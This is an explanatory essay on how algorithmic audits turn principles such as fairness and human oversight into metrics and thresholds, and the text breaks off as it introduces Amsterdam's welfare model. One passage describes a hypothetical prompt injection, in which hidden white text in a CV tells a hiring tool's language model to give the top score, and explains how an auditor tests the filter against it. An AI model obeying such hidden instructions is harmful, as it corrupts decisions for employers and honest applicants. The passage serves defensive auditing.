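# Internal and External Algorithmic Auditing: How Metrics and Risk Assessments Set the Standard for Audits

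## What is an algorithmic audit, and who carries it out?

In an algorithmic audit, also called an AI audit, someone compares evidence about an AI system, or about the organisation that builds or uses it, with a stated standard and reports the result. Audited systems include software that ranks job applicants, facial recognition, the risk scores that courts use, and the large language models behind chatbots. Some companies audit their own systems, and some hire outsiders. Journalists and academics also audit systems without the makers' invitation.

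### The parts of an audit

The vocabulary of auditing predates AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes guidance for auditors in every line of business. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and using it to judge how far the audit criteria are met.

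The object of an audit is what the auditor examines, such as a model, a product built on it, or a company's way of working. The criterion is the requirement with which the auditor compares the evidence, and it can come from a law, a contract, a technical standard or the company's own policy. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other verifiable information relevant to the criterion, such as test results or system logs. A finding is the auditor's conclusion, based on this comparison, about whether the object conforms to the criterion. It may go to the audited organisation, the public, a regulator or a court, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field.

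*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) quotes a definition from software engineering. For the IEEE, a professional body of engineers that also writes technical standards, an audit is an independent check on whether software and the processes behind it conform to the rules that apply to them, which range from regulations and standards to plans and specifications. Because the auditor judges conformance, a harmful system can pass if no written requirement rules out the harm. Passing an audit against a project's own plans is also worth much less than passing one against public law.

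These definitions require only limited independence. Under the ISO vocabulary that the EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Audit*, auditors need only be free of responsibility for the activity they audit. An employee can therefore audit a colleague's system.

A worked finding shows how the parts fit. Take an imaginary but ordinary hiring tool that reads CVs, scores them and sends the top scorers to a recruiter. The US Government Accountability Office, the federal audit office, asks auditors to develop four elements of a finding in GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, and they carry over easily:

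- Criterion: company policy promises that a person will look at every rejected application.
- Condition: the logs show that recruiters open almost none of them.
- Cause: the screen hides low scorers unless the recruiter changes a setting.
- Effect: applicants lose a job to a score that nobody checked.

### Where the practice came from

The algorithmic audit descends from accounting and from discrimination testing. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces discrimination testing to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations together. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers went through the process of looking for a home, and the results influenced federal policy. Later researchers used written applications instead of testers. Bertrand and Mullainathan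 answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four systematically varied résumés each, and the fictitious Black applicants heard back markedly less often than equally qualified white ones. As applications moved online, researchers applied the method to software, using programs that impersonate users. People outside the companies being audited carried out the best-known audits of the 2010s. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that predicts reoffending and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The Gender Shades study of 2018 found large gaps in the error rates of facial analysis systems between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

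The résumé studies didn't need a separate set of rules because their design included the criterion that two applicants who differ only in race should get the same answer. Few questions about AI systems have such a clear test. Yet the word "audit" has spread, and Vecchione and colleagues observe that it now covers almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

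*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models before release, and developers have fixed safety problems found in these tests. Such a test becomes part of an audit when someone compares its result with a stated requirement.

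An impact assessment is a more open-ended inquiry than an audit into what a system might do, and to whom. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is more loosely defined than an audit, covers the trade-offs behind a release, and is usually run by the assessed organisation. In 2018 the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility carried one out for Facebook on the human rights consequences of the company's entry into Myanmar. The two categories overlap, though, and *Outsider Oversight* gives that study as an example of a third-party audit.

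Certification is a formal statement, by a body with the authority to make it, that something meets a standard. An audit provides the basis for that statement. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a similar process in the EU's AI Act, called conformity assessment. For biometric systems such as facial recognition, an independent organisation designated by a member state checks the documentation and risk management, and the product must carry a CE label before it goes on the market.

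In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define "audit" even more narrowly. They use it to mean an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to determine what is wrong. They use "assurance" for work that also covers the processes behind the outcomes, runs through the system's whole life and helps its makers improve it. Much of the literature does not make this distinction. For example, the five-stage internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 takes place before launch and examines the development process, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's governance and security as well as its models.

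### First, second and third parties

Auditors divide themselves into three parties, but AI researchers define those parties differently than other auditors do. The first column below follows ISO, and the second follows *Who Audits the Auditors?* and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of auditing under EU law.

| | General auditing practice | Common usage in AI research |
|---|---|---|
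| First party | The organisation itself, or someone acting on its behalf | The developer's own staff |
| Second party | A customer or another party with an interest in the organisation, or someone acting for that party | A contractor of the developer |
| Third party | An independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a government agency | Researchers, journalists and others with no contract with the developer |

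A consultant whom a developer pays to examine its own product can fall into any of the three rows. She may count as first party under the ISO definition, since she acts on the developer's behalf. AI researchers would call her second party, and the developer will be tempted to advertise her work as a "third-party audit". For example, pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, hired two academics, Wilson and Mislove, who examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that many researchers then protested in an open letter because pymetrics promoted the result as a third-party audit, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. It is therefore worth checking who funded and who wrote any audit described as third-party.

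Most first-party audits are not made public. One exception is Amazon's internal review of a possible hiring algorithm, which found that the tool discriminated against women. Amazon's decision to abandon it made headlines in 2018. Other investigations, such as ProPublica's, are done by outsiders with no tie to the vendor. Raji and colleagues note in *Outsider Oversight* that auditing convention would not count such investigations as audits, even though they have exposed some of the worst failures.

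Authors use "internal" and "external" differently. From here on, an internal audit is carried out by employees who did not build the system and who report to someone outside the team that did. An external audit is carried out by people outside the organisation, whether or not it hired them.

### What the auditor can see

Access limits what any of these auditors can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, for example by submitting CVs to the hiring tool and recording the scores. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output or the activity of some of the artificial neurons. With white-box access to the full model, the auditor can inspect its weights (the numbers set by training), trace how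 a CV leads to a score, and fine-tune the model (train it further) to look for dormant abilities.

Casper and colleagues add a category that can be combined with any of these. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation, and the developer's own test results. An auditor with full access to the model but not its training data might find that the hiring tool marks down a certain word without learning that this pattern came from years of past hiring decisions.

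They argue against relying on black-box tests because a system can pass simple statistical checks for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows what the tests check can also correct those results without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because the results are concrete evidence about the system under audit and the method works whatever the model's internal design. The two positions are compatible, since treating black-box access as a minimum leaves room to argue for more. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of the leading models still had only black-box access as of December 2025. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that external auditors can only reach a model's outputs, but outsiders can be given more access, as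 the academics whom pymetrics hired were when they read its code.

### Why a criterion is hard to find

An accountant who audits a company's books checks them against established criteria. GAO gives the example of generally accepted accounting principles, the detailed rules that American companies share for their financial statements. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health, the environment and other fields, and found specific standards in nearly all of them. The inspector who decides whether a farm may label its produce organic also works from a federal standard.

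In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued AI principles, which are statements of high-level values such as human control over AI and the avoidance of unfair bias. They acknowledge the criticism that these principles are vague, but propose auditing against them until something more formal exists. The current general guidance on auditing, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), permits this because it lists an organisation's own policies as possible audit criteria, alongside laws and published standards.

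Under ISO's 2018 edition, auditors who work separately should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter, requiring criteria to be conditions that an auditor can verify or observe and that allow an "unambiguous opinion". The principle "avoid unfair bias" meets neither requirement. One auditor of the hiring tool might check whether it passes men and women at the same rate, and another whether it is equally accurate for both. They could reach opposite findings without either having made a mistake.

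Vagueness about what counts as an audit also lets the audited company choose what the audit examines. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. *Outsider Oversight* points out that this claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company collected its photographs of faces.

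The gap has narrowed since 2020. New York City law specifies what a bias audit of a hiring tool must contain. ISO has a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a risk management framework, although Kim and colleagues class both as guidance mainly for organisations' internal use. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that standards for the most capable models were at an early stage but changing fast.

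### Two routes to a criterion

Where no ready-made criterion exists, someone has to build one, and there are two main ways to do it.

The first begins with a principle. If the owner of the hiring tool has promised to treat applicants fairly, someone must turn that promise into a requirement, for example that women and men with similar qualifications have similar chances of reaching the recruiter. The requirement needs a metric, a defined way of measuring it, such as comparing the share of qualified women whom the tool passes with the share of qualified men. The metric needs a threshold, the value that separates a pass from a fail, so that the auditor has something to check. Each step involves a choice that the original promise did not settle, such as who counts as qualified, and an auditor can apply the threshold perfectly even if the metric doesn't measure what people meant by fairness.

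The second route begins with a threat, meaning a specific way harm could occur. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a CV's white background, telling the language model inside the tool to award the top score. As a safeguard, the company adds a filter that removes any text a human reader could not see. The audit criterion is then that the filter works. To test this, the auditor submits CVs with hidden instructions, compares their scores with those of clean copies, and checks the logs to see whether the filter ran on every application. She may find that the filter catches hidden text in PDF files but misses it in Word documents. She will not find threats that nobody thought to list, because she tests only for the listed ones.

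An audit can combine the two routes. In their 2020 paper, Raji and colleagues propose building the risk analysis around failure to meet a principle. Unfair rejection of women would then be listed as a threat, and the comparison of pass rates would be evidence of how well the safeguard against it works. Outsiders often have little to start from when assessing the risks of the most capable models because, as Brundage and colleagues report, neither the companies nor their evaluators typically publish substantive threat models.

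## How does an ethical principle become something an auditor can check?

Principles such as fairness and human control are abstract, so it is hard to choose a metric and a threshold for each. Social scientists have worked on the same problem for more than fifty years, because they can't directly observe qualities such as how democratic a country is. AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

### From a concept to a measurement

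Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social science term "construct" for an abstract property that people have to infer from things they can observe. Researchers infer socioeconomic status, for example, from income, wealth, education and occupation. Every such inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the literature on unfair software come from a mismatch between the construct and the data used to measure it.

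Even a measure of monthly income can go wrong in this way. Universal Credit, the British welfare payment, depends on how much a claimant earns in a month. The software added up the wages paid into the claimant's account during a one-month window, which began when she applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on March 30 and April 29 could have both payments fall in one window. The system then took her monthly wage to be £2,000 and cut her benefit. An auditor who compared the total with her bank statement would have found no error, because the addition was correct. The mistake was assuming that the wages received in any one-month window equal a monthly wage.

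*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides the path from a concept to a number into four levels. Its main example is measuring how much text a chatbot produces that demeans social groups.

- The background concept covers everything that anyone might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties the term to things people can observe. The evaluators choose the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They list the linguistic patterns that count, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, and decide to add up the occurrences.
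- The measurement instruments are the tools and procedures for counting. Human annotators need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, some training, and a trial run to expose disagreements.
- The measurements are the counts that annotators produce when they apply those instruments to a sample of the chatbot's output.

Many of the ethical choices are made in defining demeaning text. A list of patterns that leaves out slurs misses some of the most obvious examples. Disabled people might also object that the list leaves out a pattern they know well, being called "inspirational". The instruments also involve choices, such as who looks for the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) cost the least.

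According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a broad definition of a stereotype, so their crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding and could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts. An auditor who uses a score on such a test as the audit criterion cannot say exactly what a failing system has done wrong.

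Small technical decisions can matter as much. If a company promises that its model will not reproduce its training data, someone has to decide whether a copied passage must be 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long to break the promise, and that choice could settle a copyright dispute.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven aspects. The table applies them to an imaginary benefits office, where software recommends approving or refusing each claim and a caseworker decides. The office wants to show that people are in control by measuring the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that caseworkers reject.

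| Aspect of validity | Question | Applied to the override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | A year without a single override looks suspicious. |
| Content | Does the metric capture the whole concept and nothing else? | It leaves out whether the caseworker read the file. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, validated measures of the concept? | Offices with high rates should also do well when observers watch caseworkers at work. |
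| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other concept by accident? | The rate can rise because the software got worse, with caseworkers no more attentive than before. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of the metric? | Offices with higher rates should lose fewer appeals. |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already know about the concept? | If rushed staff check less, the rate should drop when caseloads double. |
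| Consequential | What happens when people use the metric? | Staff with an override target may reject sound recommendations to reach it. |

The override rate does badly on several rows. Its most serious weakness is on the discriminant row, because a low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that caseworkers approve everything without reading it.

Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree that evaluators support with argument and evidence. Wallach and colleagues add that evaluators must examine it again whenever they use an instrument in a new setting. A metric must also be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that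 much.

American healthcare provides the best-known case of poor validity in this literature. Software that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses used the cost of their care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But people with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients made up only 18% of those selected by one such model, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. An auditor who checked only whether the model predicted costs accurately could have passed it.

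### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The validity questions help to criticise a metric but don't supply one. The AI Ethics Impact Group, a mostly German team of researchers, proposed a way to build metrics in *From Principles to Practice*, a report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020). Its VCIO model has four levels. Values are general concerns such as transparency. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value. Indicators are signs that show whether it meets a criterion, and observables are the graded answers that an assessor can give for each indicator. (A "criterion" in this model is one part of a value. An audit criterion would be a required grade.)

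One criterion for transparency, for instance, is disclosure of the data's origin, and one indicator for that criterion is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The observables, from best to worst, are a complete log of all training and operating data with version control, logging by an intermediary such as the data supplier, a summary of data usage, and no documentation. The group proposed rating each value from A to G and printing the ratings on a label, which HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, compares to the energy label on a refrigerator.

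The group states that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and gives the example of a lake. Everyone wants good water quality, but people who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, while people who fish there want more, because phosphate feeds the food chain. Both sides can agree on the measuring instrument and still disagree about which reading is good. The group concludes that people have to argue for each criterion and indicator, just as they do for the values.

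A rating scheme also needs a rule for combining grades, and the German standards differ on this rule. The 2020 report treats indicators as necessary conditions, so a good result on one cannot replace another. But it lets the graded answers compensate for one another in places, and it allows for "killer" effects, where a value beyond some limit brings down the whole rating.

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into a full specification, VDE SPEC 90012, for VDE, the German association for electrical engineering and information technology. Each grade has a score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor averages the scores of the indicators under a criterion and rounds to the nearest whole number, then does the same with the criteria under a value. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, which is a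 B. Two kinds of indicator can override the average. A G on a "negative anchor" gives the criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" gives it an A.

Anchors work only within a criterion, however, and averaging above that level produces odd results. One of the three privacy criteria depends only on whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An organisation that breaks the law gets a G on that criterion. If its product earned an A on the other two, its privacy score would be (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C. A buyer who sees only the C would not learn that the organisation is breaking the law.

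VDE SPEC 90012 also sets no pass mark for its metrics. Companies, buyers and governments can choose their own.

A newer German standard, MISSION KI, adds the thresholds. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the standard draws on VDE SPEC 90012 and two other test catalogues, and uses a shorter scale from A to D. The assessor first decides how much protection each requirement needs in the application. In software that balances an electricity grid, for example, transparency matters a lot and non-discrimination matters little. Each criterion then has to reach the level that its protection need implies, and a high need requires an A. A strong result on one criterion therefore cannot make up for a failure on another, which removes the oddity in the GDPR example.

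The standard is voluntary and intended for systems below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold. Companies assess themselves, and external validation is optional. A pass means the documented measures look appropriate, but it does not quantify the residual risk. It lapses if the system's purpose changes or the company modifies it significantly.

### Linking metrics to the people affected

A VCIO rating describes a product's qualities but not whom they matter to. *The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) addresses this gap. In its method, the auditor lists the interests of everyone the system affects and separately scores the system on ethically relevant metrics, such as bias, effectiveness and transparency. A relevancy matrix then records how much each metric matters to each interest. This directs the auditor to metrics that are highly relevant to somebody and on which the system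 scores badly.

Here is a small matrix for the imaginary benefits office. The scores stand in the column headings, and the cells show relevance.

| Interest | Wrongful refusals (poor) | Clarity of reasons (poor) | Data security (good) | Wrongful payments (good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant: receive the money she is entitled to | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Claimant: contest a refusal | Medium | High | Low | Low |
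| Claimant: keep medical details private | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Agency: avoid paying people who don't qualify | Low | Low | Low | High |

Two cells combine high relevance with a poor score. Claimants lose money they are owed, and those who want to appeal cannot find out why the office refused them. Their medical details seem safe. The agency's row shows no problems, so an auditor who listed only the agency's interests would have reported that the system works well.

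The matrix does not produce the scores, so someone still has to define a wrongful refusal and decide how many are too many. Its cells are also judgements, but its advantage is that a claimants' group can object to a cell marked "Low" without knowing any statistics.

### How a company and an auditing firm do it

Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022, breaks six principles into 17 goals, and each goal into requirements that a product team has to meet and document. For example, human oversight is a goal under the principle of accountability. To meet it, the team has to name the people who will oversee the system and design the system so that they understand when and how to override it. The overseers also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The team then has to write down how it will test whether the overseers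 can do their job, including the metrics it will use.

These requirements are specific enough for an auditor to check, for example by confirming that a test plan exists. But because the product team picks the metric, an auditor who works from the standard alone can find that the team did what it planned even when the plan was too easy.

Auditing firms have to quantify results for many clients, and most keep their methods private. Eticas, one such firm, has published part of its method. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) lists 70 types of risk and traces one of them, the leaking of personal data, through to a grade. It uses results for a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public set of tests. Each trial placed an email address in the text given to the model and checked whether the model later revealed it.

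- With a plain request, the model revealed the address in 0% of trials. Eticas rates this as severity 1 on a scale from 0 to 5.
- After one example in which the model gave away personal data, the rate was 51%, which is severity 4.
- After three such examples, it was 84%, which is severity 5.

The grade is based on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest. Eticas also labels the problem "systemic" because more than one test went badly. The average leak rate across the three tests is 45%, but reporting only that figure would hide that the model largely stops refusing after a single example, which is the most useful fact for a buyer.

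The thresholds also reflect ethical judgements. Severity 5 starts at a leak rate of 60% for personal data that a user typed in herself, but at 30% for data the model picked up in training, because the person concerned doesn't know the model holds it. Someone could reasonably want both figures lower, and Eticas notes that in regulated settings a single leak may justify a higher rating.

Eticas discloses its thresholds only for this entry and describes them as a first attempt. It has run the full procedure on public test data in two areas, privacy and bias. It keeps the other thresholds private as part of its commercial know-how, so a client who gets an E on another entry can't check what the threshold was, and neither can a regulator who reads only the public taxonomy. The taxonomy lists construct validity as a separate risk, but Eticas has not yet developed a test for it.

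### A principle without an obvious number

Human oversight is harder to measure than leak rates, which are easy to count. The Eticas taxonomy's category for loss of human control is still at the "emerging" stage and has no public tests. The benefits office can illustrate the method's limits.

Suppose the office has promised that "a person decides every claim". Claimants probably understand this to mean that somebody looked at their case and could have decided differently, though in a weak sense it is true whenever a caseworker clicks "confirm". A definition closer to their understanding would require that, for every refusal, a caseworker examined the evidence, was able to recognise a wrong recommendation, was free to reject it, and had the power to make her decision take effect. An auditor can collect evidence of each of these four conditions.

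| Criterion | Indicator | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| She examines the claim | Does she open the evidence before deciding? | Logs of the documents opened and the time spent on each claim |
| She can recognise a wrong recommendation | Does she catch errors? | The share of deliberately wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject in a test copy of the system |
| She is free to disagree | Does an override cost her anything? | Productivity targets, rules on who must approve an override, confidential interviews |
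| Her decision takes effect | Does the payment follow her decision? | A sample of overrides, traced through to the payment system |

The planted errors fix the main weakness of the override rate, because the auditor knows which recommendations are wrong. They also give the office a basis for setting a threshold. Suppose caseworkers who see no recommendation decide 45 out of 50 test claims correctly, while a similar group who see a wrong recommendation on each of the same claims decide only 30 correctly. The software has then led to 15 fewer correct decisions. The office could set its threshold at a drop of no more than five. That number is still a choice, but it limits how much the software may change what people would have decided alone.

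Logs of how long a file stays open need more careful interpretation. Forty seconds on a twenty-page file is good evidence that nobody read it, but ten minutes may only mean that the caseworker left the desk. If managers start to reward longer times, staff will leave files open, and the log will no longer measure attention.

VDE SPEC 90012 also has indicators for human oversight, but they lead to a different kind of evidence. One covers whether the system interferes with the operator's decision in unintended ways. For an A, the developer has to document how much control people have, design an interface that lets them easily understand and influence the decision, and record both the system's proposal and the human decision. All of this is useful to an auditor, but an office could earn the A even if its caseworkers never catch a mistake, because the grade depends on documents and design, not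 on what caseworkers do. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the grade has weak content validity.

The specification also lets assessors skip questions, depending on the type of oversight. Hauschke and Hildebrandt distinguish a "human in command", who makes the final decision based on the system's suggestions, from a "human in the loop", who can intervene in every decision cycle. The benefits office fits both descriptions. If it picks "in the loop", it has to answer the question about interference and another about how smoothly a person can take over. If it picks "in command", it can skip both and answer questions about the expertise users need and the effort of learning the system. Suppose it would get a D and a B on the first pair, and an A and a B on the second. The first pair averages 2, a C, and the second averages 0.5, which rounds to a B, so the office can improve its grade by changing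 the label.

### Are principles too vague to audit?

Many critics doubt that this work can succeed because the ethical principles are so vague. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics call many AI ethics guidelines "toothless", and that a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines called them "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague".

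In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argues that AI ethics has copied its principles from medical ethics, but that AI development lacks several things medicine has. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and their long professional history gives their principles content. They also have proven ways to turn principles into practice, and they can lose their licence. AI developers have no comparable common aim, and their duties to employers can conflict with the interests of the people their software affects. Agreement on a word like "fairness" may therefore hide disagreement about what it requires in practice.

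Jacobs and Wallach accept much of this. They call fairness an essentially contested construct because it has several, sometimes conflicting, meanings that no measurement can reconcile. When ProPublica accused a company of bias in its score for predicting reoffending, and the company replied that the score was fair, each side relied on a different statistical definition of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute was about values, and that its mathematical form hid this from the defendants who had most at stake.

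Their answer is to write down which meaning a metric expresses. An auditor needs a definition of fairness that two auditors would apply in the same way, even if people disagree about what fairness is, and the public needs to be able to see which definition she used. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and the benefits office shows why.

"A person decides every claim" is too vague to test, but an auditor can check whether "caseworkers shown a wrong recommendation get at most five more of the 50 test claims wrong."

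But a choice can be written down and still be a bad one. A company can write a precise definition that suits it, and the auditor will apply it faithfully. The reply also depends on publication, so it is little help with thresholds that an auditing firm keeps private. And it doesn't answer Mittelstadt's point about accountability, because a clear finding changes nothing if nobody has to act on it.

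Evidence also suggests that people write down what is easy to measure. Papademas and colleagues analysed the 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue as of July 2025. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The count relies on the OECD's own labels and does not measure the tools' quality or use. Still, an auditor looking for an existing metric will find many for some principles and very few for others.

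### Who makes the choice

Each method gives the decision to a particular group. At Microsoft, the product team chooses the metrics for oversight, while Eticas itself sets the severity thresholds. VDE's rules for its specifications do not require all potential stakeholders to take part. VDE SPEC 90012 names 17 experts besides its authors and project leaders. Nine worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP, and most of the others came from universities and research or testing organisations. The list includes no trade union, consumer association or group representing the people whom AI systems assess.

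MISSION KI had a similar make-up. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) names the developers as VDE, the consultancy PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and two AI testing specialists, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. These organisations know how to write requirements that an assessor can verify, but some of them may also sell the assessments.

The content of a standard depends partly on who drafts it. The AI Ethics Impact Group made environmental sustainability one of its six values, with its own rating on the label. VDE SPEC 90012 made it one of three criteria under fairness, so good grades on the other two can offset a bad grade for sustainability. The specification also gives its top grade for a fairness definition only to developers who wrote theirs together with the target group and marginalised people. Judging by the list of experts, the specification itself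 does not appear to have been drafted this way.

Wallach and colleagues think that separating the definition from the instrument would let more people take part. A claimant who could not easily comment on a scoring script can still say whether "a caseworker opened the file" is what she understands by a human decision. They present no trial of this, and taking part requires time that claimants may not have. Consultation also has to come early. If the office asks claimants only after the test is built, they may feel excluded despite being consulted, and changing the definition would mean paying for a new test.

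## What do audit metrics show, and when do they mislead?

After people agree on a metric and a threshold, the auditor still has to interpret the result. A system can meet the threshold by luck, pass one measure of fairness while failing another, or behave differently in testing than in use.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a widely used metric for hiring tools, and New York City's bias-audit law relies on it. The auditor divides a group's selection rate, which is the share of its members whom the tool passes, by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

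The four-fifths rule, from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies issued in the late 1970s, treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a sign that a selection procedure disadvantages the group with the lower rate. It is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not prove discrimination. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, cite it as a notion of fairness that regulators have written down. They contrast it with AI safety, where much research assumes that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

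The impact ratio is easy to compute because it requires no information about who is qualified, but for the same reason it can't show whether a gap comes from biased scoring or from differences between the applicants. It also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. If a tool passes 98% of men and 80% of women, its impact ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though the tool rejects women ten times as often as men (20% against 2%).

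### Sampling error

Now suppose the auditor looks at 200 men and 200 women, and the tool has passed 100 of the men and 76 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, and the ratio is 0.76, which is below the threshold. But another 400 applicants would have given a somewhat different ratio. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

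√( (1 − 0.38)/76 + (1 − 0.50)/100 ) ≈ 0.115

Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the log ratio and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.95. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

The whole interval is below 1, which is good evidence that the tool passes women less often than men. But 0.8 is well inside the interval, so the auditor cannot tell from this sample which side of the threshold the true ratio is on. If four more women had passed, the observed ratio would have been exactly 0.8. If the true ratio is 0.76, the auditor would need about 3,850 men and 3,850 women before she could expect the interval to exclude 0.8. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one kind of job.

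### Fairness metrics that cannot all agree

The impact ratio ignores whether the decisions were correct. Other metrics count errors, and these can conflict even when the auditor has unlimited data. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity in 2017 that explains why:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Take software that flags benefit claims as likely to contain a serious error. For any one group of claimants, the symbols mean:

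- p, the base rate, is the share of the group whose claims really do contain an error.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that contain an error. The remainder, 1 − PPV, is called the false discovery rate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of claims with an error that the software misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of claims without an error that it flags anyway.

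The identity follows from counting. The software correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Each correct flag comes with an average of (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying that share by this ratio gives the false flags as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share with nothing wrong, gives the false positive rate.

The software has the same PPV (0.6) and FNR (0.3) for two groups of 600 claimants, but the base rate is 0.5 in one and 0.3 in the other.

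| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 300 | 180 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 126 |
| Missed | 90 | 54 |
| Claims without an error | 300 | 420 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | 84 |
| False positive rate | 140/300 = 47% | 84/420 = 20% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software misses the same share of errors in each. Yet a claimant who did nothing wrong is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. This can happen even if nobody treats the groups differently. When the base rates of error differ, the share of flags that are wrong, the share of errors missed and the share of blameless claimants flagged can all be equal across the groups only if the software never flags anyone wrongly.

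Equalising the false positive rates involves a trade-off. To lower group A's rate to 20% while keeping its PPV at 0.6, the software would have to miss 70% of the group's errors instead of 30%. Alternatively, it could keep missing 30% if its PPV in group A rose to 0.78, but its flags would then not be equally reliable across groups.

The ProPublica dispute involved two conflicting definitions of fairness, which Vadlamani and colleagues identify as equal false positive rates and scores that correspond to the same risk in every group. Researchers using an auditing tool called AVOIR confirmed each side's claims under that side's definition.

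An auditor therefore has to decide which error matters most, preferably before seeing the results, and say who bears the other errors. She also has to ask where the base rates come from. If officials have searched group A's claims more thoroughly in the past, they will have found more errors there, and the recorded base rates will exaggerate the real difference between the groups.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

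Amsterdam faced these choices with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city gave the model's code and test results to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which published their findings in 2025.

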